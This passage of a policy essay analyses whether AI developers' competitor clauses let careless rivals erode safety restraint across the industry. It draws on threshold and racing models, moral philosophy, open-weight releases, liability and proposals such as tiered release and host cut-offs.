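Companies have trouble measuring even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. In 2026 it was similarly unclear whether Anthropic had crossed the research threshold, which is a twofold speed-up in AI progress. Zinner reports that Anthropic put the speed-up below that level. METR, which saw the confidential version of Anthropic's report, calculated 1.97 from the same figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at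 both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If people with access to Anthropic's data can't settle this, Anthropic will find it much harder to tell whether OpenAI has crossed the same threshold.

A rival's published scores may overstate its model's abilities, as DeepSeek's apparently did for V4 Pro. A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge, because a company may keep them secret so that attackers can't plan around them, and because two companies can reach the same level of protection by different methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which helps, but such cooperation is rare.

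The mistakes a company is likely to make all push it towards loosening its safeguards. If it overrates its rival's model or underrates its rival's safeguards, it will conclude too easily that its own safeguards are pointless. Loosening them also saves it money. The company must also judge whether loosening would leave the total risk roughly unchanged, which is usually not the case for accidents. If it were 80% sure of each of three things (the rival's capabilities, the rival's weaker safeguards and the effect on total risk), and its errors were independent, it would be right about all three only 51% of the time.

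Competitor clauses are easiest to use when the rival's model is open. The company can test the model directly, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. It also doesn't have to guess how strong the model's safeguards are, because a determined user can remove them. It is still hard to estimate how many harmful users would switch.

### Has any company used its clause?

If OpenAI loosened its safeguards because a rival was less careful, it would have to say so publicly, and no such announcement is known. It might already have grounds to loosen them, because GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox might meet OpenAI's High threshold in hacking. A model can reach that threshold by automating the work of finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. Yet OpenAI chose stronger safeguards for Astra. It did not need this exception to release gpt-oss, because it had judged the model to be below the High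 threshold.

Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while careless ones continued, had not yet arisen. It would also have to disclose any major reliance on rivals in a Risk Report.

Silence from Google or Meta is weaker evidence that the company has not loosened its safeguards. Meta could compare its model with a rival's, decide that its own enables nothing that the rival's does not, and never classify it as critical. Google could decide that a model needs less security because similar ones are already public. Outsiders would see a model with ordinary safeguards and could not tell whether a rival's carelessness was the reason.

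## Does restraint unravel across the industry?

If a company weakens its safeguards because a rival is careless, other companies can cite that company when they weaken their own. Restraint could disappear across the industry this way, even if each company correctly judged that its own decision would do little harm. In 2025 and 2026 several companies weakened their written promises, and Meta and Alibaba published the weights of strong models. But most of the strongest models stayed closed, and no company appears to have announced that it dropped a safeguard because a rival lacked one.

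### Race to the bottom and gradual accumulation

Williams and colleagues describe two ways that comparisons with rivals could erode safety. One is a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the baseline for everyone. When one company drops a safeguard, the others quickly follow to avoid a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than any rival it cites would only keep it slightly above the least careful developer, however low that developer's standards are.

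A company can start the race without being reckless. When Meta decides how to release a model below its critical threshold, it weighs the model's benefits as well as its risks. Williams and colleagues point out that this may lead Meta to accept weaker safeguards, which other companies could then use as their baseline.

The other danger is that small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose five developers take turns releasing models, and each allows its new model to be 10% riskier than the latest one on the market. After ten releases, the newest model is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as risky as the one they started from, even though every developer can truthfully report that each of its releases added only 10%.

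A developer in this example would see a larger increase in risk if it compared each model with its own previous one. Four rivals have released models in between, so five increases of 10% compound to 61% (1.1^5). A fixed limit would also help. If no model could be more than 1.5 times as risky as the original, the developers would have to stop after four releases.

Baselines can move quickly. Kimi K3 did much better on AISI's simulated network attack than earlier open models, so any developer comparing its own models' hacking risk with that of the best open model had a much more lenient standard in August 2026 than in June.

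### When does one defection spread?

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives a simple model of how behaviour spreads through a group, using the example of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 starts rioting alone, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

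If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter expected newspapers to describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

The general rule is:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

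Here r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less. The process stops when r no longer changes.

The same reasoning applies to five AI developers. Each developer's threshold is now the number of others that must drop restraint before it does too.

| Thresholds of the five developers | What happens | How many drop restraint |
|---|---|---|
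| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Each one brings down the next | 5 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | Nobody follows the first | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Four follow the first at once | 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nobody starts | 0 |

In the first row, the second developer could keep three others from abandoning restraint by maintaining its own. Its decision is then worth much more than the harm its own safeguards prevent.

The last two rows are the most relevant to competitor clauses, because a clause like OpenAI's can apply as soon as one other developer has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If every company had such a clause and used it whenever it could, all of them might show restraint for years and then give it up together.

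Restraint could unravel without a real defector at the start. Suppose all five developers have a threshold of one, and one of them wrongly concludes that a rival's safeguards are weak and loosens its own. There is now a real careless developer, which gives the other four a justification to loosen theirs. Companies know little about each other's safeguards, so this is a realistic way for the process to start.

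The model leaves out several things that matter for AI companies. It treats restraint as all or nothing, but a company can drop one safeguard and keep the rest. It also gives everyone's behaviour equal weight, but Anthropic would probably care more about a change at OpenAI than at a company whose models are a year behind. And in the simple version, nobody who joins the riot can leave it, but companies sometimes restore commitments they have dropped. Still, it shows that good behaviour across an industry is weak evidence that the behaviour will last, because outsiders can't see how many companies would follow the first one to defect.

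### Racing to build powerful AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled a more dangerous kind of competition, in which several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

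A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity towards each other. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

µ determines how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is 1, the least capable team possible could catch up with the most capable one by dropping every precaution. When µ is much larger, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

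The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by changing only its own safety level. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses:

s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if that would be more than 1

Enmity lowers s because cutting precautions slightly makes a team more likely to win, and a team that dislikes its rivals cares more about winning. The number of teams matters because weaker precautions hurt a team only when it wins. Each of five equally matched teams wins a fifth of the time, so each has less reason to be careful than if there were two.

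The model also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that all know each other's. Setting µ to 1 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

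Armstrong and colleagues' main finding is that more teams and more enmity between them usually increase the danger. To their surprise, knowledge of teams' capabilities increases it too. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

As an exception, adding teams makes a disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners on safety. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

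AI companies publish benchmark scores, and outsiders test their models, so the public-information case is probably the closest to reality. In that case, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead leaves more room for caution. Anthropic's commitment to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead follows similar logic. Open models may shrink the lead, and the room for caution with it, by giving the teams behind a better starting point.

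However, the percentages in the table are a poor guide to the real chance of disaster. In the model, one AI decides everything and only the winner's precautions matter. There are no regulators, and no company can earn customers by being careful. The model is more useful for showing why teams cut corners. Every team wants to avoid a disaster, and with no enmity every team chooses complete safety. Teams take risks because they want to win themselves, not because rivals have made their precautions useless.

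### Why harms that add up should not unravel

The harm from accidents, such as bad advice from a chatbot, adds up across developers. If developer 1 causes harm h₁, developer 2 causes h₂, and so on, then:

total harm = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

When each developer's term depends only on that developer's choices, a developer that wants to reduce harm has the same reason to be careful whatever the others do. It has no threshold in Granovetter's sense, because no number of careless rivals would lead it to stop being careful.

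Misuse is different because each careless rival gives a banned user another place to go. A developer's restrictions can therefore do less for safety as others drop theirs, so restraint could unravel even among companies that care only about safety.

The risk of losing control of an AI is closer to the chatbot case, as long as each developer's risk is small and independent. Suppose precautions reduce a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. Those precautions lower the total risk by 0.896 percentage points if its four rivals are equally careful, and by 0.865 points if all four are careless. The rivals' carelessness therefore reduces the safety benefit of the developer's precautions by less than 4%.

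So if companies abandon safeguards against these harms one after another, commercial pressure is the likely cause. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year in lost sales while its rivals have the same safeguard, and $50 million once they drop it. The developer might decide that $50 million is too much, but the safeguard still prevents as many injuries as before. The developer therefore can't honestly claim that dropping it would leave the total harm unchanged, which is roughly the claim that OpenAI's competitor clause requires.

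Strict safeguards can, however, drive users to a more dangerous product. If a chatbot with 10 million users injures one in a million each month, and its strictness drives 3 million of them to a rival that injures ten in a million, the 10 million people suffer 37 injuries a month. A slightly looser version that injured two in a million but kept all its users would cause only 20. Competition can therefore create a safety reason to loosen a safeguard slightly. A company that makes this argument needs evidence that users are leaving because of the safeguard and that the rival is that much more dangerous.

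Commercial pressure can also favour caution. Williams and colleagues mention a "trust premium" for companies with a good reputation for safety, which can help them win customers, partners and staff. Such companies may also be better prepared for regulation and suffer less damage to their reputation after an accident. A bank choosing a chatbot for its customers probably cares more about the developer's reputation for safety than a teenager choosing one for fun does, so restraint may last longer in products for businesses.

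### Weaker promises and a return to open weights

The order of events doesn't show that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each weakened their written promises in response to the last company to do so, though the pattern looks a little like Granovetter's riot. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their policies in the same month, so they probably weren't reacting to each other's finished versions. Google later removed its broadest condition.

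Some American developers also returned to publishing weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. The most important move after that came from Meta, which had been publishing its Llama models since February 2023. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that open source was necessary for a good future with AI. But Fortune (2025) reported that he had also said publishing models might become unsafe after their abilities changed significantly.

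In April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights. This worried developers who had built projects on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Four months later Meta changed direction again, publishing the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a laptop, and saying it would also publish those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

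Zuckerberg explained this in an essay, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested less idealistic reasons. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness would help the company stand out, reassure investors and win political support.

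The larger model came out on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two Apple desktop computers, so its users don't need a hosting company that could ban them.

Still, Muse Spark Open probably added little to what the most capable attackers could already do. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed it behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which people could already download. He also reported that more than 20 Chinese open models were better than any Western one except Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection. Amazon's Ergo had become the best American open model by early December.

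Meta still took precautions when it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. It gave the model extra safety training and said the model met the release thresholds in its safety policy. Zuckerberg had also promised that an independent board would approve the criteria for releases and check whether Meta followed them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). These measures can influence what Meta decides to publish, but they can't stop someone from removing the safety training afterwards.

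Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, offers another possible motive, which is that European law exempts some open-source models from documentation rules. This explanation is doubtful because the exemption is for truly open-source models that pose no systemic risk, and Lambert says Muse Spark Open's licence has too many restrictions to count as open source in the traditional sense.

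Competition seems to have drawn American companies back to open weights, as with gpt-oss. But they returned because they wanted users and influence, not because they had concluded that safeguards had become pointless.

### Which leading models stayed closed?

Mozilla found that the four highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis' index on 1 September 2026 were all closed, and the next four were open. A closed model was still first after Kimi K3.1 Pro reached second place in October. OpenAI and Z.ai had also given access to strong models in stages, so some companies were willing to delay a full release.

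Alibaba, Z.ai and Meta all publish open models, and each has held back a leading model. Only Meta still appears to be doing so, which weakens the three companies' record as further evidence of restraint.

Alibaba used to offer its largest models only through its cloud business, as Interconnects noted in July 2026. It ended this practice with Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion weights that *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源* (祝, 2026) described as the largest and strongest in the Qwen series. Alibaba launched the model on 3 August and, according to 第一财经's *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026), had published its weights by 14 August. This change is evidence of movement towards openness.

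Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, showed real caution when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, but it later published them, and there is no good evidence that it has withheld a stronger model since. In mid-October, Lambert wondered why the company had released nothing newer. It might have been holding a model back, or it might not have finished one.

Meta's case is the clearest. In August it announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its best available model. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the company's most capable models, and offered access to Muse Wonder through its API. Three days later it published the promised weights as Muse Spark Open, which is weaker than Muse Wonder. As of late October, it had not published Muse Wonder's weights.

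### Commercial and safety reasons for staying closed

A developer can earn more from a strong model if customers can't get it anywhere else. It may also want to keep the model away from criminals. Both motives lead it to keep its best model closed and publish weaker ones, so a developer's choice to keep its strongest model closed is weak evidence of how much it cares about safety.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of "security and performance", according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kitson. "Security" could mean preventing misuse or protecting Meta's technology from competitors. Wang also said he expected open models to dominate the industry, and he welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open, so he was evidently not worried about sharing a model of that strength.

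The motives are easier to separate when an action serves only one of them. Muse Spark Open's licence requires companies that earn more than $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta if they deploy the model. This requirement protects Meta's income and does almost nothing to prevent misuse. The extra safety training is more likely to reflect concern about harm. Lambert estimates that it lowered the model's score on Artificial Analysis' index by about one point, which made the model slightly less attractive to customers.

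Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro also looks like a safety measure, because it makes the model less useful to the many customers who want to find flaws in their own software. OpenAI's stronger safeguards for Astra are harder to interpret, because they may prevent attacks but also protect the company from lawsuits and government intervention.

Commercial motives also explain much of the Chinese companies' openness. Interconnects argues that they first published models because they needed users, attention and feedback. Xi Jinping gave them a political reason to continue when he endorsed open-source AI in a speech the same week Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Interconnects infers that China's government doesn't consider current models very dangerous. If so, the companies and their government may disagree with Anthropic about the danger, and companies that publish their best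 models are not abandoning a restraint they once accepted.

Alibaba announced that it would publish Qwen 3.8 the weekend after Kimi K3's launch. It may already have decided to do so, but Kimi K3 gave it a strong commercial reason, because customers who could soon download Moonshot's model had less reason to pay for exclusive access to Alibaba's. Around the same time, 第一财经 published an article arguing that capable open models make it hard for closed developers to keep their prices high.

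A company that keeps a model closed mainly to earn money loses much of its reason to do so when a rival publishes an equally good one. A company worried about accidents would still have a reason to keep control, since a rival's release doesn't fix faults in the company's own model. Alibaba kept its largest models closed for years, then published its flagship less than a month after Kimi K3 appeared. Meta could face the same choice if an open model catches up with Muse Wonder.

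## Why keep the capability anyway, and what would make it worth more?

A developer may have good reasons to keep its shutdown capability even when banning a user or withdrawing a model would barely reduce total harm. For example, it may need the capability later to carry out an agreement with other developers, or a court may hold it liable for harm its model causes even if a rival's model would have caused the same harm. Governments and hosting companies could increase the capability's value by making it harder for banned users to find a good substitute.

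### Joining a later agreement

Suppose in 2028 the leading developers and their governments agree to withdraw every model above a certain level of hacking ability until people have repaired the most important software. A developer that hosts its own model could switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but one that had already published its model's weights could only promise not to publish any more.

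The chance of such an agreement may be small, but the benefit could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would prevent 1,000 units of harm, and that it has a 5% chance of happening if all five leading developers can stop their models and no chance if any one of them can't. Each developer's capability is then worth 50 units of expected benefit. If the developer's own bans prevent only 10 units, the option of joining an agreement is worth five times as much. So we can't calculate the capability's value from its present effects alone.

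The best objection is that the agreement may come too late. If people have already downloaded open models that are just as dangerous, the closed developers would cut off their honest customers while criminals kept using the open models. An open developer can still join an agreement about future models by keeping its next one closed. So the option is valuable mainly for models that are more capable than any published one, or for models that might cause a catastrophe without anyone misusing them.

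### Setting an example for regulators

Williams and colleagues suggest that companies that take safety measures early may gain more influence over how governments design and apply regulation. If a company tells legislators that nobody could withdraw a model with hundreds of millions of users, the legislators can point out that Anthropic withdrew one. They can also learn from that withdrawal which customers needed an exemption and what those customers lost.

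But legislators should be suspicious of a company that recommends its own practices. AI Frontiers points out that closed developers can comply with licensing, export controls and uncertain liability rules more easily than open ones because they have custody of their models. A law that required every developer to be able to withdraw its models would effectively ban open weights. That might be justified for the most dangerous models, but it would also remove the closed developers' cheapest competitors.

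### Liability

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. This test protects a developer if the criminal would have used another model instead. But some legal systems abandon the test when several parties contribute to the same harm, as in the asbestos example. Williams and colleagues think the same reasoning could apply when someone uses several companies' models to make sexual images of a person without consent.

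A developer that learns its model is contributing to harm can at least stop contributing by withdrawing the model, unless it has published the weights. Publishing them may also make it liable for versions that others have altered. According to AI Frontiers, California, New York and three other states have tried to codify or expand developers' liability for what third parties do with their models.

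However, a company can reduce its own liability without making anyone safer. Banning a dangerous customer helps protect the company even if the customer then commits the same crime with an open model. The law could even discourage honesty about risk. A company is more exposed to liability if it weakens safeguards against a danger it has already recognised, so a cautious lawyer might advise it not to write the danger down.

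### Glover on "someone else will do it"

Philosophers have examined the excuse that an act is harmless because someone else would do it anyway. The best-known discussion, Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. He admits it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses.

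Glover first deals with acts whose effects are real but too small to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they have doubts about this, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. Each still eats a hundred beans and the villagers still go hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it.

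This principle applies to many AI accidents. If a flattering chatbot makes 100 million people very slightly worse at judging their own ideas, its developer can't excuse itself by saying nobody noticed.

The principle does not help when an act changes nothing. If a banned criminal can do exactly the same damage with an open model, the ban does not prevent even a fraction of the harm. Glover accepts that an act with no effect on the outcome isn't wrong because of its consequences. He also rejects the common reply "What if everyone did that?" If every scientist took such a job whenever someone else would otherwise take it, the answer would be the same as before. If we ignore what other people will do, we may get terrible advice. For example, a country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country disarmed.

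Glover's own answer is to look harder for the side effects of refusing. The scientist who refuses could do useful research instead, while his replacement may never have cared whether his work was useful. A public refusal can also change what colleagues think of the job. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Some side effects also reinforce themselves, which he calls spirals. When a small party loses votes, it looks less likely to win, so it loses more. A developer's restraint can matter in the same way if dropping it would lead rivals to drop theirs.

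Glover acknowledges that side effects don't always justify refusing. If his scientist is unknown, can't find other work and has a large family to support, refusing could do his family great harm and influence nobody. A small, little-known developer could be in a similar position. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like Bertrand Russell, Glover's example of someone whose refusal could matter enormously.

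A developer might also refuse to help a terrorist simply because it doesn't want to be the one who helps. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who act on it but doubts that they always act rightly, because other people may suffer when they refuse.

Fairness is another reason to take part. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping others push a car uphill, because they then have to push harder. He doesn't think failing to vote is unfair in this way, because it doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's essay, replies that people who care about fairness may object to shirking even when it burdens nobody. AI developers are closer to the people pushing the car, because a developer that drops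 its safeguards can take customers from careful developers and make it more expensive for them to stay careful.

### Parfit's rescue missions

Derek Parfit (1984) discusses a similar case in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes whether he dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. By this reasoning, two developers whose models both help a terrorist can both act wrongly, even if either model alone would have been enough.

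Parfit thought that joining a good cause can be a mistake when enough other people have already joined. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped underground, and the weight of four people on a platform would raise the lift and save them all. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people elsewhere. If he joins the other four, he can claim a fifth of the credit, or twenty lives, but they would have saved all the miners without him, and the ten people elsewhere die.

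Now suppose only four people are available, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. He should stay, because all hundred miners die if he leaves, even though his share of the credit for saving them would be only twenty-five lives.

An agreement that needs every leading developer is like this second case, because each developer's ability to shut down its model is necessary. A developer that acts alone while a rival publishes an equally good model may be in a worse position than anyone in Parfit's example. Such a developer is like someone who stands on the platform when too few others have come to raise the lift. If he could be saving ten people elsewhere, a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can fairly say his effort is wasted.

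Parfit gives another case of waste, in which a thousand people can each add a pint of water to a cart going to wounded men in the desert. Each pint gives each man only a few drops, but everyone should contribute because together they relieve terrible thirst. Once the cart is full, another pint would only make it overflow, and Parfit says that a latecomer has no moral reason to add one.

Parfit (1988) later changed his explanation. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, he says of his earlier appeal to groups that "the mistake was mine". He now thought the effects that each person had reason to expect could explain all these cases. A shooter who doesn't know about the other one expects to kill, so he acts wrongly. If the two agreed beforehand to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely. When success depends on other people joining in, a person should try if there is any chance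 that enough of them will and trying requires no sacrifice, but a sacrifice is pointless if nobody else will join.

This later view suits AI developers, because they don't know what banned users or rivals will do. A ban has some expected benefit as long as the user might not switch. Even a tiny chance can justify a sacrifice if the stakes are high enough. In the 1984 book, Parfit supposes that one vote has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding an American presidential election. If the better candidate would benefit 200 million people, the vote's expected benefit is twice what the average person would gain. We can use the same calculation to estimate the value of being able to join a future agreement, though nobody has a good estimate of how likely the agreement is.

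### Could the money do more good elsewhere?

A developer that sells access to its model already hosts the weights, so keeping the ability to shut the model down costs little extra. Using that ability well costs more, because the developer has to pay for monitoring and loses customers when it wrongly bans them or refuses reasonable requests.

Some of that money could go to defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as repairing old hospital software or checking orders for dangerous biological materials. They also protect people from criminals who were never the developer's customers. If most banned users switch to a good open model, a ban might keep only 14.5% of the value it would have without that model. Money spent on bans would then have to be about seven times as effective, before counting users who switch, to match money spent on general defences.

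Restrictions can also make legitimate users less safe. If a closed model refuses to help a security researcher, the researcher may download GLM-5.2, which refused none of the hacking tasks in SaferAI's tests. Nobody is monitoring that model if the researcher then makes a dangerous mistake. AI Frontiers also argues that society loses something when only a few companies control the best models. Outsiders can inspect an open model for hidden faults, experts can adapt it to their own field, and businesses can keep their data without trusting a company's promise.

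This argument is strong against strict safeguards that stop few criminals and annoy many honest users. It is weaker against monitoring, because monitoring also catches accidents and AI agents acting on their own, and rivals' models barely reduce that benefit. A company that cut its monitoring team also might not give the savings to hospitals.

In August 2025, AI Frontiers said that the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages, but it accepted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's control over access measurably lowered some risks. The largely automated break-ins that Anthropic reported in 2026 now make the claim of negligible advantages hard to defend.

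### Rules for every frontier developer

If every leading developer had to meet the same standard before publishing weights, a rival would be less likely to release a comparable dangerous model. Banned users would then be less likely to have an equally good model to switch to.

No such standard existed in July 2025, when Özcan and colleagues described how one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Anthropic had warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general measure of ability. That measure did not test weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common test to check this.

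Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set risk thresholds and publish their testing methods. Developers would then have to show that a model was safe enough before publishing its weights. AI Frontiers opposes most restrictions on open models, but it would accept a requirement for outside testing and a written explanation of the decision to release. Both would have models tested before release, though they would disagree about what to do when a model failed.

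A national rule would not be enough, because people can download models published in other countries. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 post on open models, says there is no plan for this problem. It quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* and expected much stronger closed AI systems to detect and stop terrorists who use open ones. The post replies that this would require worldwide surveillance of open-model users, which few AI leaders are willing to advocate and no country could easily impose.

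Developers could try to agree among themselves, but American competition law makes this risky. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

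A joint slowdown would weaken the premise that rivals will carry on whatever one developer does. Even if the lawsuit fails, it makes companies more nervous about acting together, and so makes a joint slowdown less likely. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the competition experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance might be enough for companies to share information about dangers. A law requiring all of them to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with each other.

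### Safeguards inside open weights

A banned user loses more if the open alternative is of little use for causing harm. Developers of open models can work towards this by removing dangerous material from the training data, which weakens the premise that the open model serves the user nearly as well.

Filtering has had mixed results so far. Casper and colleagues report that it works best when developers remove whole areas of science or engineering, and poorly for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. One filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Hacking knowledge is especially difficult to filter because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Researchers also don't know how often a model can work out dangerous information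 from the harmless text that remains.

Özcan and colleagues describe two other early-stage methods that try to stop people from altering a finished model. One adds defences that are hard to remove by retraining, and the other encrypts the weights so that only people with a key can modify them. Casper and colleagues think that someone with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this expensive. That could stop a lone criminal but probably not a government.

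New safeguards also can't improve models that people have already downloaded. If an attacker can already get what he needs from GLM-5.3, safeguards on the next open model won't stop him. Safeguards in open weights are useful only for abilities that no unprotected open model has yet.

### Tiered release

Developers could also give different people different levels of access to a model. Özcan and colleagues suggest that ordinary models could remain open to everyone, while only approved researchers could download the most dangerous ones. UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers, already limits access in a similar way. Other researchers could use the dangerous models in a closed environment without receiving the weights.

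Under tiered release, fewer people could get a comparable model. Researchers could still study how a model works, which would preserve some of the benefits of openness.

One leak would undo it. If 100 institutions hold the weights and each has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 63%. With ten institutions, it is under 10%. A developer would therefore have to keep the group small and require strong security, which would exclude many of the people who benefit most from open models. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any level of open release.

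### Cut-offs by hosting companies

Few people can run the largest open models themselves, so a banned user who wants one will usually have to go to a hosting company. If hosts checked customers' identities and monitored for serious misuse, they could stop some of the people closed developers had banned. This would weaken the premise that switching to an open model is easy.

The table uses the earlier substitution model to estimate how much this could matter if hosts stopped half of the harmful users who would have switched, or if safeguards made the open model 60% as effective as the closed one.

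| Measure | Harmful users who switch | Effectiveness of the open model | Value the ban keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% | 14.5% |
| Hosts cut users off | 45% | 95% | 57% |
| Safeguards in the weights | 90% | 60% | 46% |
| Both | 45% | 60% | 73% |

Hosts would be more effective if they shared information about dangerous users with closed developers and with each other. But a shared list would make mistakes much more harmful, since an innocent person could lose access to every good model at once. Hosts would need to let people appeal.

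A criminal could also choose a host that doesn't check, perhaps in another country, or rent general-purpose machines and install the model on them, in which case the company that owns the machines may not know which model is running. Hosts will matter less if smaller models become good enough, because people can run those on their own computers. Meta's Muse Spark Open already runs on two desktop computers. Host-level cut-offs are therefore most promising for abilities that only very large models have.

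### The debate over banning Chinese models

Kimi K3's launch in July 2026 revived Washington's interest in restricting Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that officials were considering limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, which would discourage companies from using the models without forbidding it. The year before, the Commerce Department had looked into adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology.

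Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over Moonshot's alleged copying of Anthropic's Fable model, according to SmarterX's *A Chinese Open Model Just Matched OpenAI and Anthropic*. Nearly 200 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, urged the government not to cut off the Chinese models that many start-ups use, and one founder predicted that hundreds of companies would fail instantly if it did. Many companies prefer Chinese models because they are cheaper, even though American ones are more powerful, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). A White House official called reports of a coming ban "baseless speculation", and Mozilla reported that by September the government had decided against one.

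A ban on Chinese models would aim to make comparable open models unavailable, but it would mostly affect people who obey the law. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that a ban could be almost impossible to enforce because people can download the weights. Dean Ball of OpenAI called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable". A ban could still stop American companies from hosting the largest Chinese models, which would inconvenience criminals who can't run them themselves. It might also bring some law-abiding users back to closed models with better safeguards, though others would choose American open models.

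Even a perfectly enforced worldwide ban would have gained only a few months. In early December, the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one was 177 days behind. If dangerous uses take six months to surface on average, about 62% of them would surface within the longer lead and 40% within the shorter one. That is a substantial benefit, but a real ban would achieve much less of it and still hurt the start-ups.

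### Limiting remote access to chips

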